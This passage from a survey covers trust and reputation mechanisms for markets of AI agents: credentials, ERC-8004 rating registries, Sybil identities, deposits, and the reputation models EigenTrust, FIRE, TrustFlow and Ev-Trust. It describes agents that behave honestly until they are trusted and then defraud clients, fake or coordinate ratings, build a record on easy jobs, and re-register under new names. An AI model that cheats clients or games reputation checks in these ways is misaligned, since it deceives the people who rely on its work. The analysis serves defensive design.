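If the credential costs a reliable provider nothing, this reduces to Mittal's main condition, c > g, where c is the extra cost of faking the credential and g is the gain from overclaiming. Becoming reliable is then worthwhile if it costs no more than the gain minus the price of the credential.

The test with three passages could serve as such a credential. Suppose customers pay 9 for a translator they believe capable and 2 for one they believe incapable, so the gain from looking capable is 7. Translators can retake the test with new passages, but pay a fee for each attempt. A capable translator needs about 1.03 attempts on average to pass, and an incapable one about 9.6. A fee between 0.73 and 6.80 per attempt therefore makes the test worth taking only for capable translators. If passing led to ten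 contracts, the gain would be 70, and the fee would have to be at least 7.3. The fee must rise with the amount of work that passing brings, or incapable providers will keep retaking the test until they pass by luck.

Mittal illustrated the theorems with a simulation in which reliable providers succeed 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55%, so the gain is 0.37. Half the providers were reliable at the start. When providers' descriptions went unchecked, the success rate fell to 55% within a few rounds. When a credential cost 1.5 times the gain to fake, 58% of providers invested in reliability, as the theory predicted. Customers could identify these providers, so the success rate stayed near 92%. When Mittal varied the cost of faking, the market switched between the two outcomes exactly where that cost equalled the gain.

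In chains of five agents that delegated to one another, the final result was correct barely 5% of the time with unchecked descriptions, but more than 80% of the time with credentials and a check at each step that caught half the errors.

Mittal warns that these magnitudes come from stipulated parameters and "carry no empirical weight about real systems". The simulation used no language models and assumed that customers could tell whether an answer was correct. It confirms that the model behaves as the theorems predict, but not that real agent markets do.

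The model also leaves out overconfident providers and capable providers that intend to shirk. It assumes that providers know their own reliability, but Mittal is particularly concerned about agents that are wrong about themselves. An overconfident translator expects to pass the test, so the fee won't deter it, though the test may still stop it. A capable translator that intends to shirk can get the credential as cheaply as an honest one. A credential therefore has to be combined with a deposit or the threat of losing future business.

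### Claims, proofs, stakes and reputation compared

Hu and Rong compare six grounds on which one agent can trust another. For the Georgian translator, they would work as follows:

| Ground for trust | What the consumer relies on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The translator's own description | The description may be false |
| Brief | A certificate from a third party | The issuer may be careless, or the skill may have declined |
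| Proof | Technical evidence of what software ran | The software may translate badly |
| Stake | A deposit | Nobody may detect the failure |
| Reputation | Ratings from earlier customers | The ratings may be false |
| Constraint | Limits on what the translator can access | The translation may be wrong |

Secure hardware could repair part of CA because it can attest that a provider is running a particular program. A consumer could then insist that the provider run an unmodified copy of CA, which would compare the weight with the threshold. A malicious owner could still raise the weights by posing as a satisfied customer.

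Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough and that requirements should rise with the stakes. They would accept claims and certificates for tasks that can do almost no harm, and add small refundable deposits where harm is limited and reversible. For high-stakes work, they would require proofs or several independent checkers, with deposits or insurance matched to the worst possible loss. Reputation could help rank candidates but never replace these safeguards. Their conclusions come from analysing the designs, not from experiments.

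Having "several independent checkers" review the firm's contract may offer less protection than it seems to. Mittal points out that agents with similar training data often make the same mistakes, so most of the checkers may approve the same wrong clause.

### ERC-8004 in practice

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording information about agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party controls. It has three registries, one for agents' identities, one for ratings, and one for independent checks of their work. According to the security notes in Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an early version of the standard, the technology can't guarantee that advertised capabilities are "functional and non-malicious". The standard leaves that to the ratings and checks, but agents don't have to support either. It also leaves penalties to whoever runs the checks.

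Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected the records of more than 170,000 agents on three blockchains, from the launch in January 2026 to 13 May. They found no working registry for independent checks on any of the three main networks, so the part of the standard best suited to detecting false claims was missing. Many of the identities were placeholders:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
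|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid description and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Typical cost of lifting an agent's average above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study that also found many registrations but little activity.

The ratings don't share a scale. Under the tag "review", some customers on Ethereum rated out of 5 and others out of 100, so a score of 4 could mean excellent or terrible. The registry also accepts almost any number. To move the plain average of n ratings to a chosen target, an attacker needs to submit a single rating of

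(n + 1) × target − n × current average

A single rating of −1,800 would reduce a translator's average from 90 to 0 if the translator had 20 earlier ratings. If the registry limited ratings to between 0 and 100, an attacker could still raise the average of a translator with 20 ratings from 70 to 90 by adding 40 perfect scores, for about 11 cents on Base. Most agents have so few ratings that one more is enough to change their average substantially.

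The early version of the standard allowed only scores from 0 to 100 and required the provider's permission for each rating. Requiring permission keeps strangers from attacking a provider, but it may let the provider exclude dissatisfied customers. In the deployed version, anyone except the agent's owner or operator can rate it.

Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of raters, depending on the blockchain, as probably coordinated because their accounts traced back to the same source of funds. Shared funding doesn't prove coordination, since unrelated people may have received their first funds from the same exchange. Removing the flagged raters' ratings would leave 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base with no ratings.

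Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, limiting each rater's influence and requiring evidence of a real transaction. They also recommend that the cost of changing a score grow with the money that depends on it, for example by extending the deposit rule from providers to raters, so that a dishonest rater loses a deposit. At the time of the study, the median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of a rating.

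The firm's agent could ignore every rating that lacks proof of payment, but at most 0.6% of ratings on any of the three blockchains include such proof. Even a genuine payment proves little if the translator's owner also controls the customer, because the money goes back to the owner.

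## Guarding against providers that cheat after earning trust or change identity

A translator with many genuine, accurate ratings can still cheat the firm on its next contract, because ratings only describe past work. It may behave well until customers trust it with something valuable, build its record on easy jobs, or cheat only customers whose complaints carry little weight. If its record suffers, it may return under a new name. These strategies matter wherever customers choose providers by their records, as in FIRE.

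### When honesty pays

Suppose honest work earns a translator a profit of m per period, and a profit next period is worth δ times as much to it as the same profit now. This continuation factor, δ, reflects both the translator's patience and the chance that it will still be in business. If every customer leaves for good once it cheats, it loses

δm + δ²m + δ³m + … = δm/(1 − δ)

Honesty therefore pays if the one-time gain from cheating, over and above the current period's honest profit, is at most δm/(1 − δ). With m = 1 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 9, or nine periods' profit. It falls quickly under less favourable conditions:

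| Condition | Largest gain from cheating that the loss of business deters |
|---|---|
| Customers notice at once and all leave | 9 |
| Customers notice only a quarter of the time | 2.25 |
| Customers notice ten periods later | 3.1 |
| The translator will probably leave soon (δ = 0.5) | 1 |
| Competition has pushed the price down to cost (m = 0) | 0 |

The last row shows the risk of always hiring the cheapest provider. A translator that makes no profit on honest work loses no future profit by cheating, so the firm has to pay somewhat more than the translator's costs. If a hasty draft saves the translator 4, a profit of 0.44 per period is enough to deter it when customers always notice, but the profit has to be 1.78 when they notice a quarter of the time.

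The firm may not discover a botched penalty clause until somebody invokes it. Tomašev and colleagues propose lowering a provider's reputation retroactively when an error surfaces after the job has closed. This preserves some of the deterrent, but providers still give a distant loss less weight than an immediate gain.

A translator can also cheat several customers before any of them reports it. If it gains 1 by cheating on each of twelve open contracts, its total gain is 12, which exceeds the limit of 9 even though no single contract does. Tomašev and colleagues recommend automatic "circuit breakers" that withdraw an agent's permissions as soon as its reputation drops suddenly. These can limit the damage only if customers check their translations promptly.

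### Cheating once the record is valuable enough

A provider with a better record gets more business, so it has more to lose by cheating, but it also gets larger jobs, so it can take more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this conflict for AI agents that can abandon their identities. In each period, an agent either works honestly for a fee or takes part of the customers' money entrusted to it and restarts with a poor reputation. The amount entrusted depends on the agent's ratings and the length of the track record behind them.

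In their main numerical example, the fee is 6% of the money entrusted, and a cheat can take 70%. Suppose the continuation factor is 0.9 and reputations change very slowly. The fees from honest work, now and in future, are then worth 0.06/(1 − 0.9), or 60% of the money entrusted. Cheating takes 70%, so each increase in business makes it more attractive. With a factor of 0.95, the fees are worth 120% and more business makes the agent more reliable. In general, temptation grows with reputation if

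share that a cheat can take > fee/(1 − δ)

This is the repeated-dealing condition again, applied to each unit of money entrusted.

Restarting has a fixed cost in the model, so an agent with little business stays honest. By the model's formulas, the agent with a factor of 0.9 starts to cheat once its business exceeds about 45% of the maximum. Until then it is honest because honesty is in its interest, so its record would not reveal that it will cheat later. When Gatta and colleagues let reputations change faster, the temptation to cheat no longer always rose with reputation.

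The result casts doubt on a common way of allocating oversight. Tomašev and colleagues propose strict limits for low-trust agents and minimal intervention for high-reputation ones. This saves money on checks, but the most reputable agents are the ones that need checking when the amount an agent can take by cheating grows faster than the value of its future business.

A deposit that grows with the agent's business can reverse the effect, so that the temptation to cheat falls as reputation rises. In the example with a factor of 0.9 and a 3% cost per period for tying up the money, a deposit of about 14% of the business is enough. But larger deposits make extra business less profitable, so honest agents put less effort into quality. Effort also falls as an agent's rating approaches the maximum, because there is less to gain from improving it. These results come from a mathematical model, which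 Gatta and colleagues have not yet tested on data from real agent markets.

### Easy jobs before a valuable one

Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A translator with 50 successful newsletters and no failures has a beta estimate of 51/52, or 98%, well above the two thirds the firm needs for its contract. But it had almost nothing to gain by cheating on a newsletter, so the firm can infer little from that record about whether the translator will be honest when cheating would bring in 20.

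Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, simulated a version of this attack with 100 agents and five kinds of work. The malicious agents first did good work in code generation, while accomplices praised them. They then moved to security reviews and did bad work. The attack succeeded at these rates:

| How consumers chose a provider | Attack success |
|---|---|
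| At random | 22% |
| One EigenTrust score for all kinds of work | 38% |
| A separate EigenTrust score for each kind | 22% |
| Linked scores, without penalties | 33% |
| Linked scores, with loss of deposits after proven fraud | 3% |

A single score for all fields did worse than choosing at random, because it carried the attackers' reputation into a field where they meant to cheat. Separate scores for each field prevented this but did no better than chance. The linked scores let a reputation in one field partly count in related ones, and most of their success came from the penalties.

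The simulation supplied proof whenever an attacker delivered bad work, and getting that proof is the hardest part in practice. When only a quarter of bad jobs produced proof, attacks still succeeded only 9% of the time, but attackers made a small profit. The false-positive rate was 55%, so the system would have penalized many honest agents. Zhang and colleagues say that real use would require better thresholds and a way to appeal.

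Separate records also disadvantage honest providers, which have to start again in each new field. Linked scores reduce this disadvantage. Honest newcomers to a field started at 0.0146 under linked scores and 0.0019 under separate ones.

### Reputation that follows the topic

Seliuchenko (2026), in *TrustFlow*, avoids fixed categories by giving each agent a reputation vector, a list of 384 numbers in the same format that language software uses to represent the meaning of a text. The direction of the vector shows what the agent is good at, and its length shows how much trust it has accumulated. When one agent hires another, it passes on some of its own reputation:

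new reputation = 0.85 × sum of (link weight × relevant part of the client's reputation) + 0.15 × starting profile + outside evidence

The version that did best in the main test counts only the component of the client's reputation that points towards the topic of the job. If a client with a reputation of 0.8 in law and 0.1 in medicine hires a translator for a medical document, only the 0.1 counts. A consumer then compares its request with each agent's vector, and the agents that match best come first.

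Seliuchenko tested TrustFlow on ten requests with 50 agents in eight fields, measuring what share of the top five agents for each request worked in the right field. The share was 78% without an attack. It fell to 74% when two medical agents boosted each other, and stayed at 78% when two finance agents boosted each other and also contacted well-connected agents in other fields.

There were only 50 recommendations, so a change of four percentage points is two recommendations. The measure also counts a dishonest medical agent as a correct answer to a medical request, so it shows whether the attack disrupted the sorting by topic but not whether consumers avoided cheats. The rankings are better evidence, because two malicious agents that sent out 148 links still ranked 39th and 42nd out of 50.

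TrustFlow doesn't yet discount old links, so a translator that earned its reputation in legal Georgian and then starts to cheat there keeps that reputation until enough moderators flag it. In the test, flagging two malicious agents cut their reputations by 60% to 66%.

### Choosing victims

A translator can also serve some customers well while cheating others. A client that orders every week can punish bad work by leaving, but a firm that needs only one contract can only warn others. Its warning may not count for much, because methods that guard against lying witnesses give little weight to reports from strangers. A translator can therefore choose to cheat customers whom nobody has reason to believe.

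Average ratings hide this kind of cheating well. If nine regular clients rate the translator +1 and one newcomer rates it −1, all in the current round, its trust value in FIRE is 0.8. The disagreement lowers the deviation reliability only from 1 to 0.82. Another newcomer would learn more from other one-time customers, whose ratings might all be −1. But it would have fewer reports to go on, and the translator's owner could pose as a satisfied one-time customer.

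### Returning under a new name

The loss of 9 in the basic condition depends on a bad record staying with the provider. If a new identity is free and newcomers earn as much as established providers, a provider can cheat, switch identities and keep earning 1 per period. It then loses nothing by cheating, so any gain makes cheating worthwhile.

Making newcomers earn less restores the loss. If a provider earns nothing in its first k periods, a cheat that returns under a new name loses

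δm(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ)

An honest newcomer has to go through the same k periods. With m = 1 and δ = 0.9, the expected value of an honest career without them is 10, and the two effects compare as follows:

| Periods without profit | Largest gain from cheating that this deters | Share of its career value that an honest newcomer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 41% |
| 10 | 5.9 | 65% |
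| 20 | 7.9 | 88% |

In this model, the deterrent is always nine times the share that honest newcomers give up, so a designer cannot create the deterrent without imposing that loss. *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes the convention as making newcomers "pay their dues". It concludes that this can sustain a large degree of cooperation even when identities are easy to replace, but only at an inherent social cost.

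SPORAS, an early centralised system that Huynh and colleagues compared with FIRE, started newcomers at the lowest possible reputation, so nobody could improve a score by changing names. However, this gave an honest newcomer no better a reputation than a proven cheat. FIRE treats newcomers more favourably because its exploration covers only providers with no trust value, which gives a discredited translator a good reason to return under a new name.

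The seminar slides *Cheap Pseudonyms* list charging for identities as another remedy. An entry fee of about 4.1 would deter as much cheating as five periods without profit. The fee wastes less, since someone receives the money and customers can use good newcomers immediately. However, it excludes honest providers that cannot afford it or expect to stay only briefly.

A provider that cheats will keep its old identity if its damaged record is still worth more than a blank one. Gatta and colleagues found that forcing cheats to restart generally made cheating worthwhile in fewer situations than letting them continue with a lower rating, because a long track record kept some of its value. A system therefore has to penalise newcomers as well as lower the ratings of cheats, so that a provider can't avoid the consequences of cheating by either keeping its identity or taking a new one.

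### Many identities at once

A single owner may also run many identities at once, called Sybil identities. The owner of one translator could register ten identities for it and so get most of the trial contracts from consumers that choose at random among unknown providers. The owner could also build good records on all ten in parallel. When one identity cheats and loses its customers, another with an established record takes over, so the owner avoids the loss that newcomers normally face.

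Waiting periods do little to stop a provider from using many identities, because it can wait with ten as easily as with one. Extra identities add to its burden only if it has to do real work, pay a fee or leave a deposit for each one.

Seliuchenko describes four features of TrustFlow that make Sybil identities less useful:

- A group of identities can't accumulate more reputation than its starting profiles and outside evidence support, however often its members praise one another.
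- Each agent has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its links, so adding links weakens the existing ones.
- A link that comes with a payment has ten times the weight of one whose content nobody can inspect.
- Links between agents that appear to have the same owner count for less.

The last feature depends on detecting common ownership through shared payment accounts, access keys or registration details. An owner that keeps these separate can avoid the discount but has to maintain more accounts and pay any fees and taxes on transfers between them.

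### Why faster forgetting helps cheats recover

The short half-life that helps a consumer notice a provider's lost ability also means that past cheating soon stops counting. The table shows both effects for a consumer that keeps all its ratings, weights them as FIRE does and needs a two-thirds chance of success. The translator starts with a long record of +1 ratings and every failure earns −1:

| Half-life of a rating | Failures before the consumer stops hiring | Successes needed to regain trust after 20 failures |
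|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 1 | 2 |
| 5 rounds | 3 | 8 |
| 20 rounds | 12 | 12 |

The firm's agent might see the new successes in witness reports or observe them itself on small jobs. The short half-life is fair to a translator that has recovered from a faulty update, but it also shortens the punishment for a cheat. By the formula for newcomers, cheating costs 1.7 if regaining trust takes two periods of work without profit, 5.1 if it takes eight, and 6.5 if it takes twelve.

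No single half-life suits both problems, because consumers need to forget successes quickly when a provider loses ability but remember failures for a long time when it cheats. A designer could use a short half-life for good ratings and a long one for bad ratings. This would reveal a loss of ability quickly and still make a cheat work for a long time to restore its record. However, a provider that was incapable and has since improved would have to wait just as long, unless the consumer had evidence that its failures came from a lack of ability.

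### Counting failures more heavily and limiting exposure

Giving failures more weight has a similar effect to remembering them for longer. If each failure counts three times, a translator that fails a third of its jobs appears to succeed only 40% of the time. But one that succeeds 80% of the time appears to succeed only 57% of the time, so the firm rejects it even though it exceeds the two-thirds requirement. A translator now has to succeed about 86% of the time to be accepted. Translators that accept hard documents suffer most, since even good translators fail at some of them.

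Weighting results by what was at stake partly avoids this problem. A botched contract that cost the firm 10 should lower the record more than a botched newsletter that cost it 1, and a good contract should raise it more than a good newsletter. Fifty good newsletters would then no longer outweigh everything else in the record. Someone other than the provider has to set the weights, because the provider would prefer to describe its easy jobs as important.

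Consumers can also limit what a new provider could gain by cheating. Tomašev and colleagues suggest capping the value of its transactions, and the cap can only go as high as the condition allows. If a new provider earns no profit for its first five periods, its identity becomes more valuable with each period it completes, so the safe limit rises from 0.6 in the first period to 1.2, 2.0, 2.8 and finally 3.7. During these periods, a capable newcomer has to turn down larger contracts.

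The limit applies to the total a provider could take in one period, not to each contract. If twelve consumers each allow a gain of 0.6, the provider could take 7.2 in total, so somebody has to track its open jobs. An owner with ten identities would also get ten separate limits. For a large contract, the firm could order the translation in parts and check each one before sending the next. This keeps the possible gain small even with an established translator, though the work takes longer and the terminology may need extra checks for consistency.

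### An evolutionary test with language-model agents

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ev-Trust*, studied whether honesty can spread when agents copy the strategies that earn most. A provider can deliver high quality, deliver low quality, commit fraud or decline. A consumer hires the provider it trusts most and pays more if the trust value exceeds a threshold. The share of honest providers changes according to an equation from evolutionary biology, called the replicator equation:

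rate of change = honest share × dishonest share × (earnings from honesty − earnings from fraud)

The earnings include future business, because a trusted provider is more likely to get work. Honesty can therefore hold out against a small number of cheats if

weight of future business × high payment × increase in the chance of selection > cost of good work − expected penalty for fraud

In one of the paper's examples, good work costs $5 and the high payment is $15. If the expected penalty is $1 and a good reputation raises the chance of selection by 40 percentage points, the weight must exceed (5 − 1)/(15 × 0.4), or 0.67. If noisy ratings halve the increase to 20 points, the weight must exceed 1.33. As in the repeated-dealing condition, honesty depends on whether consumers can tell good work from bad.

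Ev-Trust updates its trust in a provider after each job using two measures. One is how closely the reply matches the request in meaning, provided that it meets explicit requirements such as length. The other is how far the reply differs from the provider's usual replies, because a sudden change may mean that the provider has started to cheat. Both measures compare texts by their general meaning, so they would probably fail to detect a translation error that reverses a penalty clause. The client would need another check for accuracy.

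The test used 100 agents running on GPT-5 Nano for 100 rounds. At the start 20% of them were malicious, and in round 60 a further group of malicious agents arrived, equal to 30% of the population. One type of provider began honestly and then switched to fraud, another saved money by delivering low quality, and a third behaved at random. They took part in these shares of all interactions:

| Method | Honest at first, then fraudulent | Low quality | Random |
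|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrust | 12.9% | 10.1% | 8.2% |
| Beta Reputation System | 17.0% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
| Payments for truthful feedback | 23.0% | 11.8% | 11.3% |
| Ev-Trust | 9.5% | 14.2% | 10.5% |

Ev-Trust was best at keeping out providers that cheat after earning trust, but EigenTrust was better against the other two types. Some agents changed their strategies during the test, so agents of a malicious type didn't always do bad work. Over the 100 rounds, the share of high-quality work rose from 79% to 98% under Ev-Trust and from 78% to 85% under EigenTrust.

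Wang and colleagues did not test what happens when a cheating provider returns under a new name. Newcomers start with a trust value of 0.5, and in the paper's worked example a consumer accepts any provider with at least 0.45. A provider whose trust had dropped below 0.45 could therefore become acceptable again by re-registering, so the encouraging results may not hold where providers can easily change identity.

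### Making an owner answer for its agents

If every identity belongs to an owner that can't replace it, a provider can't erase a bad record by taking a new name. Cheating then brings the full loss of 9, with no burden on honest newcomers. An owner with several agents may lose even more. If it has five that each earn 1 per period, and customers abandon all of them when one cheats, it stands to lose 45. Customers need to distinguish cheating from honest mistakes, because a mistake by one agent could also damage the other four.

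Zhang and colleagues propose identifying an agent by cryptographic fingerprints of its program and settings, together with a verified owner whose name can stay private. When the owner changes the model or its instructions, the new version remains linked to the old one, so consumers can see that the translator has changed and the owner can't present the update as an unrelated agent. In a prototype, generating a proof took about 39 to 48 seconds in most tests, and about three minutes with 16 kilobytes of data. Checking a proof took less than a tenth of a second. Such proofs would be too slow to generate for every message but practical for occasional audits and disputes.

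However, somebody has to verify the owners, and this gives the verifier some of the authority an open system is supposed to do without. If it verifies them carelessly, a cheat can register through other people or shell companies. If it is too strict, it excludes honest owners who lack the right documents or don't want to identify themselves.

Even when identities are reliable, a reputation system may record misconduct against the wrong party. Tomašev and colleagues describe a trustworthy agent that faithfully carries out a user's malicious order. For example, a customer might tell a translator to soften a penalty clause, then give the result to the other party as an accurate translation. The other party's complaint would look the same as if the translator had cheated on its own. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question or refuse such requests, and audits to distinguish malicious orders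 from failures by the agent. To clear its name, the translator would have to show the customer's signed instructions, which may contain confidential information about the contract.
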